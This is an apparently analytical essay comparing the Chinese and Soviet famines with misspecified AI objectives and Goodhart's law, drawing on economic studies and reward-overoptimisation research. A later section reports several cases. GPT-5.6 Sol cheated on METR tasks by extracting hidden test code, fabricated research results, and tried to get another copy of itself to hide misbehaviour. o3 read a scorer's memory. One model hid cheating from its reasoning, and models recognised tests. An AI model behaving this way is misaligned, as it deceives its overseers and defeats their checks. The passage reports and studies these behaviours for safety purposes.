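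To estimate how many people died because of the rule, Meng and colleagues approximated the harvest the state had expected from each province by projecting the harvest of two years earlier forward at its previous growth rate. They compared death rates across provinces and years between 1954 and 1964. Where the harvest met or exceeded the forecast, death rates were broadly similar, and where it fell short, they tended to rise with the size of the shortfall. The results imply that with no shortfall the death rate would have been about 10.3 per thousand, close to the average of 10.7 in the three years before the famine.

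On this basis, they attribute 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths to the inflexible and progressive rule. This result depends heavily on the shortfall varying between provinces. The estimates imply that there would have been hardly any extra deaths if every province had had the average shortfall, about 15 kilograms of grain per person.

Meng and colleagues call the calculation crude. It cannot separate deaths caused by officials taking too much grain from deaths caused by their slowness to send any back. The rule is also not independent of the other causes. The Leap damaged farming, which made the harvest miss its forecast, and the quotas then turned the shortfall into hunger, so both can be causes of the same death.

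### Lost harvests, exports and sparrows

In *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang (2005) used provincial production data to estimate how much several factors contributed to the fall in the harvest. The government had expected collective farms to become far more productive, so it moved labour and other resources from farming to industry. It also took so much grain that peasants were too weak to work properly. Li and Yang attribute 61 per cent of the fall in output to these two policies. This figure is a share of the lost grain and cannot be read as a share of the deaths.

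Procurement after the 1959 harvest also reduced the next harvest. Villagers left with too little grain were weaker in 1960, and many had eaten their seed. Output fell again, so the state had less grain to collect.

Kasahara and Li tried to compare the causes of death directly. They had death rates for 1,803 rural counties and the output and procurement figures they needed for 760 of these. They were especially interested in exports. China exported 1.9 million tonnes of grain in 1957 and 4.1 million in 1959, partly to repay Soviet loans. These exports were mostly rice and soybeans, so counties that specialised in those crops had to deliver more when exports rose.

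Kasahara and Li compared counties according to the crops they grew. They predicted national exports of each crop from world prices, so that local conditions would not distort the comparison. Death rates rose more in counties more exposed to exports. As a check, they looked at death rates in the same counties four years earlier and found that the later export demands did not predict them. The effect was stronger in counties far from a railway or with few party members, where Kasahara and Li suggest the authorities found it harder to verify shortages or send grain back.

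They then asked how many fewer people would have died in 1960 if one condition in 1959 had been as it was in 1957:

| Condition restored to its 1957 state | Reduction in excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest that the state took | 61% |
| Grain output | 45% |
| Area sown with grain | 36% |
| Procurement rule, which responded more to the current harvest | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

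These percentages should not be expected to add up to 100, and they don't. Sown area and weather affected output, while exports and the procurement rule affected the share that the state took. Even the two broad causes add up to 106 per cent, because deaths rise increasingly fast as food runs short, so restoring either one would save some of the same people.

This also explains how exports of only 2.8 per cent of output in 1959 could matter so much. They took food from counties where people already had very little, and the state could not return it once it was exported. Kasahara and Li estimate that even with total exports unchanged, moving the burden away from the fifth of counties with the least food would have reduced excess deaths by about 6 per cent.

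In the reverse experiment, which applied the Leap's more rigid procurement rule to the better harvest of 1957, the death rate in 1958 would have risen by about 2.2 per thousand. The actual rise in these counties between 1958 and 1960 was 14.7 per thousand. The rigid rule did most of its damage when production also collapsed.

Their estimate for the rule is slightly below Meng and colleagues' range. Their data are better suited to the question because county records let them account for lasting differences between places and for political changes within each province. According to both studies, the rule was important but explains less than half of the deaths.

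Part of the harvest failure came from the 1958 campaign against sparrows, which the government pursued despite scientists' warnings that the birds kept down crop pests. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well each county suited sparrows and compared harvests before and after the birds disappeared. For each standard deviation increase in suitability, the decline was 5.3 per cent larger for rice and 8.7 per cent larger for wheat. The state went on collecting grain, which made the losses worse. Mortality was 9.6 per cent higher in the highly suitable counties, which Frank and colleagues calculate amounts to nearly two million excess deaths.

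The measure is how suitable a county was for sparrows, so the more suitable counties could have suffered for some other reason. A Cato Institute brief on the same research reports that rice and wheat yields had returned to their original levels by 1965, after the government reversed the campaign. The recovery fits the explanation, but the government had also abandoned many other harmful policies by then.

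These studies provide little evidence on whether the targets themselves did harm, a question Liu and Zhou (2019) examined in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*. From 1958 the central government set most counties a grain yield target based on their location, and all the targets seem to have been unrealistically high. Liu and Zhou compared places on either side of a boundary where the target changed. Land and weather should be much the same on both sides, so a sudden difference in famine severity probably comes from the difference in targets. They found that higher targets led to excessive procurement and famine.

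This is the most direct evidence that the quota figure itself mattered, but so did the ambitions of local leaders. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate by James Kung and Shuo Chen that political radicalism raised procurement enough to explain about 16 per cent of the deaths.

### The Soviet famine and ethnic Ukrainians

Meng and colleagues suspected that inflexible procurement also contributed to the Soviet famine. They cite the historian Robert Conquest, whose figures imply that rural Ukraine kept enough grain in the worst year for about 1,671 calories per person per day. As in China, this was well above the survival level they calculated, and mortality seemed higher in the more productive regions.

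Nancy Qian, one of the three, later studied the Soviet case with the economists Andrei Markevich and Natalya Naumenko and reached a different explanation. They assembled regional data on population, harvests, procurement and deaths. They agreed that Ukraine had produced enough food in 1932 to avoid famine, but found that mortality in 1933 rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in a region's population and was unrelated to the region's productivity.

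The same pattern appeared outside the Ukrainian republic, so mistakes by that republic's officials cannot fully explain it. Planned quotas and actual grain collections were both higher where more Ukrainians lived. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian estimated that bias against Ukrainians accounts for up to 77 per cent of famine deaths in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus together, and up to 92 per cent of those in Ukraine.

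The estimate is "up to" because the calculation attributes to bias all the extra mortality associated with a larger Ukrainian population after accounting for the other factors in the data. If Ukrainian districts shared another disadvantage missing from the data, the calculation would count its effects as bias too. In separate work on Ukraine, Naumenko estimated that collectivisation explains up to 52 per cent of excess deaths there and weather at most about 8 per cent. This is compatible with the joint study, because collectivisation may have killed more people where officials treated them worse.

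Mark Tauger, a historian of Soviet agriculture, published a critique of several of Naumenko's papers in 2023. He has long argued that natural causes such as plant disease and pests made the 1932 harvest far smaller than official figures suggest. Estimates based on temperature and rainfall could miss much of this damage. If he is right, the claim that Ukraine had enough food is much weaker. But a smaller harvest would not explain why officials planned to take more grain from places with more Ukrainians, or why mortality was also higher in such places outside Ukraine, unless crop disease happened to be worse in those places.

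One can also accept the pattern but dispute what it reveals about intentions. Stalin's government may have taken more grain from Ukrainians because it expected them to resist, without wanting them to die. Historians can use regional statistics to show that officials treated Ukrainians worse, but they need orders and correspondence to establish why.

### Which causes resemble a misspecified objective

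The well-informed planner in the sceptics' objection also helps separate the causes of the deaths. False beliefs or the rigid rule caused the deaths that such a planner, with the same goals as Mao's government, would have prevented, and those goals caused the rest.

Such a planner would have spared the sparrows. The government wanted more grain and the campaign gave it less, so the error lay in its beliefs about how crops grow. The VoxDev summary of the research similarly describes the campaign as not irrational on its face, and attributes its failure to indirect effects that its designers did not foresee. But the state ordered villagers to kill sparrows, which gave them a bad proxy for a good harvest. Whether the campaign resembles a misspecified objective therefore depends on whether the AI corresponds to the state or to the villagers.

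Moving workers out of farming looks more like a flawed goal, since the plan gave steel great weight, but in Li and Yang's account it also involved a false belief. The government thought collective farms would produce much more, which would have allowed them to spare the workers. Planners who knew this was false would still have wanted steel, but they would probably have kept more people in the fields, if only to have grain to export.

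Fixed quotas can cause a famine even when the government's goal is good. Meng and colleagues give an example in which a government wants two farming regions and a city to eat equally well. Each needs 100 tonnes of grain. In a normal year the regions grow 250 and 170 tonnes, and the government knows that one year in five the harvest will be a fifth smaller. It sets quotas that would give each 134 tonnes on average, but it cannot change them in time when the harvest is poor. In a bad year the more productive region keeps only 94 tonnes and goes hungry, while the city still eats 134.

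This is strong evidence for the sceptics, because the best-measured cause of the Chinese famine does not require a misspecified objective. However, the quotas were so deadly partly because the state wanted so much grain. Meng and colleagues stress that an inflexible rule need not lead to famine. It did in China because the government misjudged the harvest while trying to take an extremely large part of the surplus. A government that gave more weight to the risk of starvation would have accepted less grain in good years, as in the last row of the table of quota rules.

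An optimiser would make the same mistake if its designers gave it a minimum to respect but no reason to stay above it. If it were told to collect as much grain as possible while leaving each village at least 100 units, it would plan to leave exactly 100, because leaving more would lower its score. A small error in its forecast would then leave the villagers short, even though the designers had set a minimum for them. This missing safety margin is the closest match between the quota rule and a misspecified objective. Better forecasts would make the errors smaller, but the system would still have no reason to leave any grain spare.

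Exports are the clearest case of the state putting grain to a use it valued more than feeding the countryside. Some grain left the country before the leaders understood how bad the harvest was. But China was still a net exporter in 1960, when, as Kasahara and Li note, the leaders knew that some people were starving. That year they also decided to repay the Soviet debt in five years instead of sixteen. Better information would not have prevented the 1960 exports, because the leaders accepted the harm.

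The share of deaths attributed to the goal depends on where one draws this line. Kasahara and Li estimate that exports alone account for about 15 per cent of the 1960 deaths. Blaming the goal for the whole increase in the state's share of the harvest would raise the figure to 61 per cent, but that includes deaths from the loss of grain that officials might have left in the villages if they had known about the harvest in time and been able to lower the quotas.

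The famine is an imperfect analogy for a misspecified objective because Mao's government knowingly accepted some of the harm and continued. The designers in the AI argument would be horrified by the result and would change the objective if they could. The analogy fits better from the peasants' point of view, because a government that gives their lives too little weight endangers them whether it does so by oversight or by choice.

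If Soviet officials deliberately took more grain from people because they were Ukrainian, the closest AI counterpart is a person who uses a capable system to hurt others. Writing objectives more carefully would not prevent that. If Tauger is right about the harvest, more of the Soviet deaths came from a natural shortage and a government that kept collecting grain despite it. The Soviet famine would then look more like the Chinese one.

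## False reports: who was misinformed, and who would be with AI

People who see the Chinese famine as an error rely heavily on the claim that Mao's government did not know how little grain there was. Its officials certainly sent it false reports. They reported harvests for 1958 that were more than twice the real size, and most kept reporting high yields in 1959 as people starved.

### How officials produced a false harvest figure

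In November 1957 Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how he then attacked senior colleagues who wanted a slower pace, including the premier, Zhou Enlai, until they confessed to mistakes. Cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for the faster pace, was promoted to the Politburo, the party's inner leadership. By the summer of 1958 local officials could easily see that optimistic reports were safer to send than cautious ones.

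Officials began to compete to report the highest yields. On 8 June 1958, village officials in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Before the end of the month, officials in Hubei and Hebei had claimed more than double that, and in September officials in Qinghai claimed more than four times the Henan figure. The rice record rose even faster. By 5 September it had reached about 450 tonnes per hectare in Guangdong, or 45 kilograms of rice from every square metre. The official press celebrated these records, and officials whose harvests were merely good looked half-hearted.

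The leaders knew that officials exaggerated, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that even after an allowance for exaggeration the harvest would be 425 million tonnes, and at worst 375 million. Statisticians later put it at about 200 million. A larger allowance would not have solved the problem, because some provinces lied much more than others. Suppose Tan had simply halved every figure that Fan and colleagues list for 1958 (in millions of tonnes):

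| | Reported harvest | Real harvest | Half the reported harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 25.0 |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| All 22 provinces listed | 417 | 186 | 209 |

The total would have been only about 12 per cent too high, but Tan would have estimated Shandong's grain at twice the actual amount and Jilin's at little more than half, although Jilin's reports were the most honest. If a government had divided its demands according to these estimates, it would have taken far too much from Shandong, and Jilin's officials would have learned to exaggerate as officials elsewhere did.

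Fan and colleagues argue that the state based its demands for grain directly on the false figures. From 1955 to 1957 it had fixed deliveries for three years at a time, according to each field's normal yield. From 1958 it used an estimate of the coming harvest, and officials were promising an enormous one. This conflicts with Meng and colleagues' account, in which quotas were based on older harvests and boasts had little effect on them.

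The boasts did damage either way, because Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with so much grain, and at his suggestion farms planted less. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, while yields were also falling. Kasahara and Li's figures suggest that the smaller area cost many lives, though farms also planted less because so many workers had left.

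An official who had claimed a huge harvest could not easily say a few months later that he had nothing to deliver, because he would have to admit that he had lied or explain where the grain had gone. Many accused villagers of hiding it and searched their houses for grain that did not exist. A few local officials reported shortages in 1959. The central government told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that they had, although the hunger had become worse. In the summer of 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, who had criticised the Leap and its inflated figures, and other officials learned not to make similar criticisms.

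Accurate figures still existed. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the genuine numbers in case the central government asked for them later.

### Ambition and grain

Fear explains why officials lied about the harvest. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) looks at ambition to explain why some took more grain than others. It compares provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them. Alternates had much to gain from promotion because full members enjoyed far greater privileges and power, but few full members could expect to rise further, to the Politburo.

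Kung and Chen found that excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher in provinces run by alternates, which corresponded to roughly 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They concluded that political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. Meng and colleagues cite this estimate, but the journal's editors later issued an expression of concern about the article. American Political Science Review's *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including misdescribed statistical models and wrongly calculated indicators. Nobody can rerun the original analysis because Kung and Chen say the data are unavailable.

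Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, made a stricter comparison, between officials just above and just below the line separating alternates from full members. These officials should be much alike, so a jump in procurement at the line probably reflects the rank itself. Near the line, the difference was three times as large as the average difference between all alternates and all full members. Kung suggests that this may be why Mao promoted a few low-ranked radicals shortly before the Leap, to show comfortable full members that zeal could still be rewarded. The result supports the idea that ambition mattered, but Kung also co-wrote the original study, so it is not independent confirmation. The 16.83 per cent figure remains unreliable.

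### What the leaders knew

Nobody recorded what Mao believed about the harvest from month to month, so Fan and colleagues tried to infer it from where the grain went. The central government decided how much grain left each province, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. If the people who controlled a flow of grain knew about a shortage, they would be expected to adjust that flow.

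Fan and colleagues used provincial figures from 1954 to 1966 and measured the severity of the famine in four ways. One was the deaths of young children, which they took from a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. Another was the fall in the harvest. For every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average, their estimates imply these changes, other things being equal:

| Year | Grain leaving the province | Grain sold back to its villages |
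|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 28 tonnes less | 22 tonnes more |
| 1956 | 29 tonnes less | 26 tonnes more |
| 1959 | No clear change | 15 tonnes more |
| 1960 | No clear change | 11 tonnes more |
| 1961 | 12 tonnes less | 5 tonnes more |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined crops, the central government took less grain from the affected provinces. It did not do this in the two worst years of the famine, although provincial officials were already sending grain back to hungry villages. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine in 1959, but the central government did not know until the end of 1960.

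A government that knew about the famine and chose not to help would have left the same record, so Fan and colleagues need a separate argument that Mao would have acted if he had known. They point out that peasants were the party's base, that hunger had brought down Chinese dynasties, and that Mao eventually reversed his policies. In October 1960 he learned about Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died the previous winter and spring. He then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Grain imports rose from about 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961.

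Mao's papers make it hard to believe that he was completely ignorant of the food shortages and false reports. On 17 April 1959 he forwarded a table of food shortages to provincial leaders, under his own heading about 25 million people in fifteen provinces having nothing to eat. On 29 April he wrote to officials at every level, down to the leaders of village production teams, telling them to ignore their superiors' targets and consider only what was possible. If a field had yielded 300 jin last year (a jin is half a kilogram), he wrote, another 100 or 200 would be very good, and talk of 800 or 1,000 was bragging. He also admitted that pressure from above had produced many of the lies.

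Before the 1959 harvest, Mao knew that some people were hungry and that the figures were false. He may have thought the hunger would pass, since food often ran short in the Chinese countryside in spring. But the harvest fell by 15 per cent, and the state collected at least a tenth more grain than the year before.

Historians disagree about how to interpret this. Frank Dikötter argues that Mao knew enough and pressed on regardless. He quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics who have studied the record of that meeting reply that Mao was talking about cancelling industrial projects and that half the people dying was a figure of speech. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein argues that Mao tried to correct the worst excesses until the middle of 1959 and then wilfully returned to them.

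Bernstein's account fits the evidence best. The central government may well not have known the famine's scale until late 1960, but after April 1959 it must have known that people were hungry, and it kept exporting grain. The leaders' ignorance makes the famine look more like an error, but they also kept collecting grain, which suggests indifference.

The leaders had also made themselves ignorant by punishing people who told them the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a formal model of how this can happen to a perfectly rational dictator. Repression reduces the immediate threat to him but means he would lose more if he fell. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

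### An AI in the planner's place

A capable AI would reject a report that someone had grown 45 kilograms of rice on a square metre. It could also check reports without trusting the officials who sent them, by estimating the harvest from weather and soil, as Meng and colleagues later did, or by measuring crops from satellite images. The ignorance of 1959 therefore need not recur. In the state-as-AI version of the comparison, this removes the deaths caused by false reports but not those caused by the government's goals.

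However, an intelligent system can still be misinformed. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could leave autocrats even worse informed. Machine learning finds patterns in data, and frightened citizens and ambitious officials produce much of the data in an autocracy. The system may then repeat the ruler's own prejudices and make them seem mathematically sound. Elections and a critical press can expose such mistakes in a democracy, but an autocrat has silenced the people who would point them out. Farrell and colleagues cite China's recent campaign against rural poverty, whose success President Xi Jinping had credited partly to big data. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city flats to improve the statistics.

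Farrell has since described these arguments as plausibility claims. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), he reports a test in which the political scientist Eddie Yang used a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content to score ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. The model was poor at recognising dangerous speech because people who censor themselves seldom provide examples of it. Adding more Weibo posts hardly improved its accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the Chinese state did not censor them, improved it considerably. In a later conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that the more a state represses its people, the less its AI can learn about them.

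Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also argue that AI hides the autocrat's lack of knowledge without correcting it, because bad data looks more authoritative once a machine has processed it. They note that local officials still decide what goes into the system, and supply numbers that make them look competent. During a run on rural banks in 2022, for example, officials in Henan reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest.

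Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* argues the opposite, that a ruler who can rely on machines for surveillance depends less on human agents with interests of their own. This is compatible with Yang's result, because machines help most where they can observe something directly. A satellite can detect a failed crop whatever the county secretary reports, but a program that works from his reports depends on him as much as Mao did. These writers are discussing fairly simple prediction systems. A far more capable AI might infer from the absence of complaints that people are afraid, though it would still have to guess what they were afraid to say.

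### Overseers in the planner's place

If the AI is well informed, its supervisors may be the ones who receive false reports. This is the cadre-as-AI version of the comparison, and tests of current models provide some evidence for it.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

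Sol cheated too often for the measurement to mean much. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

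METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated gives 71 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is very wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remain for several of the long tasks that matter most. Tan had a similar problem with the provincial harvests. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly, so no single rule corrects the total.

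METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the general trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. According to R&D World, OpenAI itself acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." The fabricated results are the closest counterpart to the invented harvests.

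In June 2025 METR had already reported that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. When asked to write a faster program, o3 searched the scoring software's memory for an answer the software had calculated, and returned that.

A model can learn to report falsely without fear or ambition. In training, a program scores the model's attempts, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a faked success scores as well as a real one and takes less work, training makes faking more likely. Asking for honesty may not help much while the scoring stays the same. In April 1959, Mao wrote to officials asking for honest figures, but their careers still depended on large ones. METR's researchers similarly found in 2025 that telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. Developers have an advantage over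 Mao because they can change how they score a model and retrain it.

The comparison also holds only if someone acts on the false result in a way that hurts other people. That did not happen with Sol's time horizon, because METR found the cheating and published all three figures. Its staff could report a disappointing number without fearing for their lives. The risk is greater where the people checking the work want it to succeed or don't know how to recognise a faked result.

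### Checks that the planners lacked

AI developers have ways of checking a model's work that had no equivalent in 1959. They can record everything it does, including its chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they answer. OpenAI let METR read Sol's chain of thought. OpenAI also monitored the model's use inside the company and caught incidents including attempts by Sol to make another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

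METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI caught such overt behaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would probably show up too. It partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training models on the content of their reasoning. This policy matters because, in an OpenAI experiment from March 2025, a model penalised for reasoning openly about cheating kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A chain of thought is therefore a little like the genuine figures Xue told his statisticians to keep, which were useful only as long as nobody got into trouble for writing them down.

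Even without such pressure, the record can be incomplete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, the hint appeared in the record only about 25 per cent of the time for their own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Developers can trust these records fairly well when they show misbehaviour, but much less when they show none. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

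Developers can also repeat a test thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one detail at a time. Mao's colleagues toured the countryside, but local officials staged what they saw. Repeated tests give a good estimate of how often a model cheats under particular conditions. They are a weaker guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects the cheating rate. Sol also showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, much as county officials could during an inspector's visit.

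Finally, researchers can examine the computations inside a model, which is like checking what a cadre believes without asking him. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could study the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This is encouraging, but the successful teams knew there was something to find, and some of their clues came from the training data rather than the model's internals. Inspection can help confirm a suspicion, but developers cannot yet rely on it to show that a model is hiding nothing.

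## Whether competence removes the danger or increases it

The false harvest reports of 1958 misled China's planners about a plan that also gave too little weight to villagers' lives. A more competent planner would have corrected the figures but would have had no reason to change the weight. The causes of the famines can be sorted by whether the objective was sound and whether the people pursuing it knew what they were doing:

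| | Good knowledge | Bad knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Good objective | No famine: a state that wants villagers to eat lowers its quotas when the harvest fails | The campaign against sparrows; quotas fixed before the harvest, even by a state that wants everyone fed |
| Flawed objective | China's grain exports in 1960, when the leaders knew that people were starving; heavier collections from ethnic Ukrainians, if officials intended the harm | Moving farm workers into steel in the belief that collective farms could spare them; collecting grain in 1959 on the strength of invented harvests |

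Knowledge here includes the ability to act on it in time, which is why fixed quotas appear in the right-hand column.

Sceptics of the comparison with AI are right that better knowledge prevents the famine if planners want people fed. The question is harder if planners want steel above all. An understanding of farming would still have saved some lives, but knowledge could also have made things worse. In 1960 some villagers survived by illegally eating unripe crops, and a state that could watch every field would have stopped them.

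Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, gives an example in which an agent does good and then harm as it gets further with its task. Neth's example concerns happiness and beauty, but it works equally well with steel and food. Call the amounts x and y, and let the true value be x + y. Resources allow any combination for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, worth 6.64. Suppose an agent starts with 3 of each and maximises steel alone:

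| Stage | Steel | Food | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Some food given up for steel | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| All food given up for steel | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

An agent too weak to get past the second stage does only good, but a stronger one gives up the last two units of food to gain a quarter of a unit of steel.

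The outcome also depends on the starting point. An agent that begins with 2 of each, worth 4, still ends slightly better off, at 4.25. Neth therefore adds the condition that people already have some of a thing the proxy omits, and that losing all of it would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere. Under that condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves them worse off than when they started. Food meets this condition as well as anything could. But the example assumes that food contributes nothing to making steel, so it leaves out the partial protection that workers get from being useful.

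### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and some are easier to fix with knowledge than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. Its examples include school tests and wind measurement, but the famines also provide examples of most of the four kinds.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. Suppose a county's measured grain surplus equals its real surplus plus a random error. A planner who picks the counties with the largest measured surpluses picks partly for real grain and partly for errors that happen to be high. If the real surpluses and the errors vary equally, a county that measures 100 tonnes above average will have a real surplus only 50 tonnes above average, on average. None of the main causes of the famines fits this well, because the errors of 1958 were mostly lies rather than accidents.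 Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. But it is fairly mild, because in this simple case a higher measurement still means more grain on average, and a planner who knows how large the errors usually are can allow for them.

*Extremal* effects appear when pursuing a measure leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Sowing more seed gives more grain up to a point, but during the Great Leap Forward, farms sowed so densely that the seedlings choked one another. Procurement has a similar threshold, because taking more grain harms villagers little while they have a surplus but may kill them once it has gone.

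*Causal* effects appear when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Rich countries made a lot of steel because they had railways and factories that needed it, so steel output was a fair sign of industrial strength. Villagers who melted down their cooking pots raised the output without building any industry. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to put windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

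*Adversarial* effects involve another agent with aims of its own. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A much better documented case is that of cadres who made up harvest figures because their careers depended on them.

In all of these cases, the effect of competence depends on whether the mistake lies in the agent's beliefs or in its objective. A planner who wanted grain and understood crops would stop sowing too densely, because crowding reduces the harvest. But a planner whose objective was to maximise the amount of seed sown would sow as densely as possible, and the better this planner was at obtaining seed, the worse the harvest would be.

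### Experiments with a flawed measure

AI researchers have seen something like this on a small scale. Developers who train a language model on human preferences cannot ask a person to judge every answer. Instead, they collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers and use these to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model, which serves as a proxy for what people want.

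*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this process continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns). This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimised against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

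Their simplest method was to have the language model write n answers to a question and keep the one that scored highest with the proxy. A larger n means a more thorough search. They measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For this method it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, then:

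gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score rises from zero, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on searches of up to 60,000. The gold score also rose and then fell under reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores, but it followed a slightly different formula.

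Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects from models this weak, and warn that their formulas may fail for models that can manipulate the proxy.

In the same experiments, larger proxies gave better results, as did proxies trained on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also compared optimising a model with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Using a more capable model therefore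 did not make the flaw in the proxy worse, though more optimisation did. This counts against the simplest claim that capability makes a flawed objective more dangerous, but only weakly, because they tried only two sizes and both are tiny by 2026 standards.

Later researchers found the same pattern in training methods that use human preferences directly, so doing without a separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with judgements by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

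Retraining the proxy on fresh feedback helps, but each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers retrain at regular intervals, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from ten rounds to twenty adds only as much as going from one to two. They extrapolated this from their formula, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

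Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Both their theory and their experiments suggest that the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the improvement grows by about 41 per cent. Developers who allow the divergence to grow faster than the logarithm risk over-optimising. In this setting, skill at pursuing a proxy helps only up to a limit set by how much feedback people have given the system.

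Heavy optimisation of a proxy does not always reduce true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* summarises mathematical work in which the result depends on whether extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. If they are, a very high score usually means a very good outcome, and further optimisation keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common, a very high score usually means a large error, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of probability distributions. The paper regards the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. It argues that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimisation stops helping, because that would require the objective that the designers were unable to write down.

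### Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's theorems

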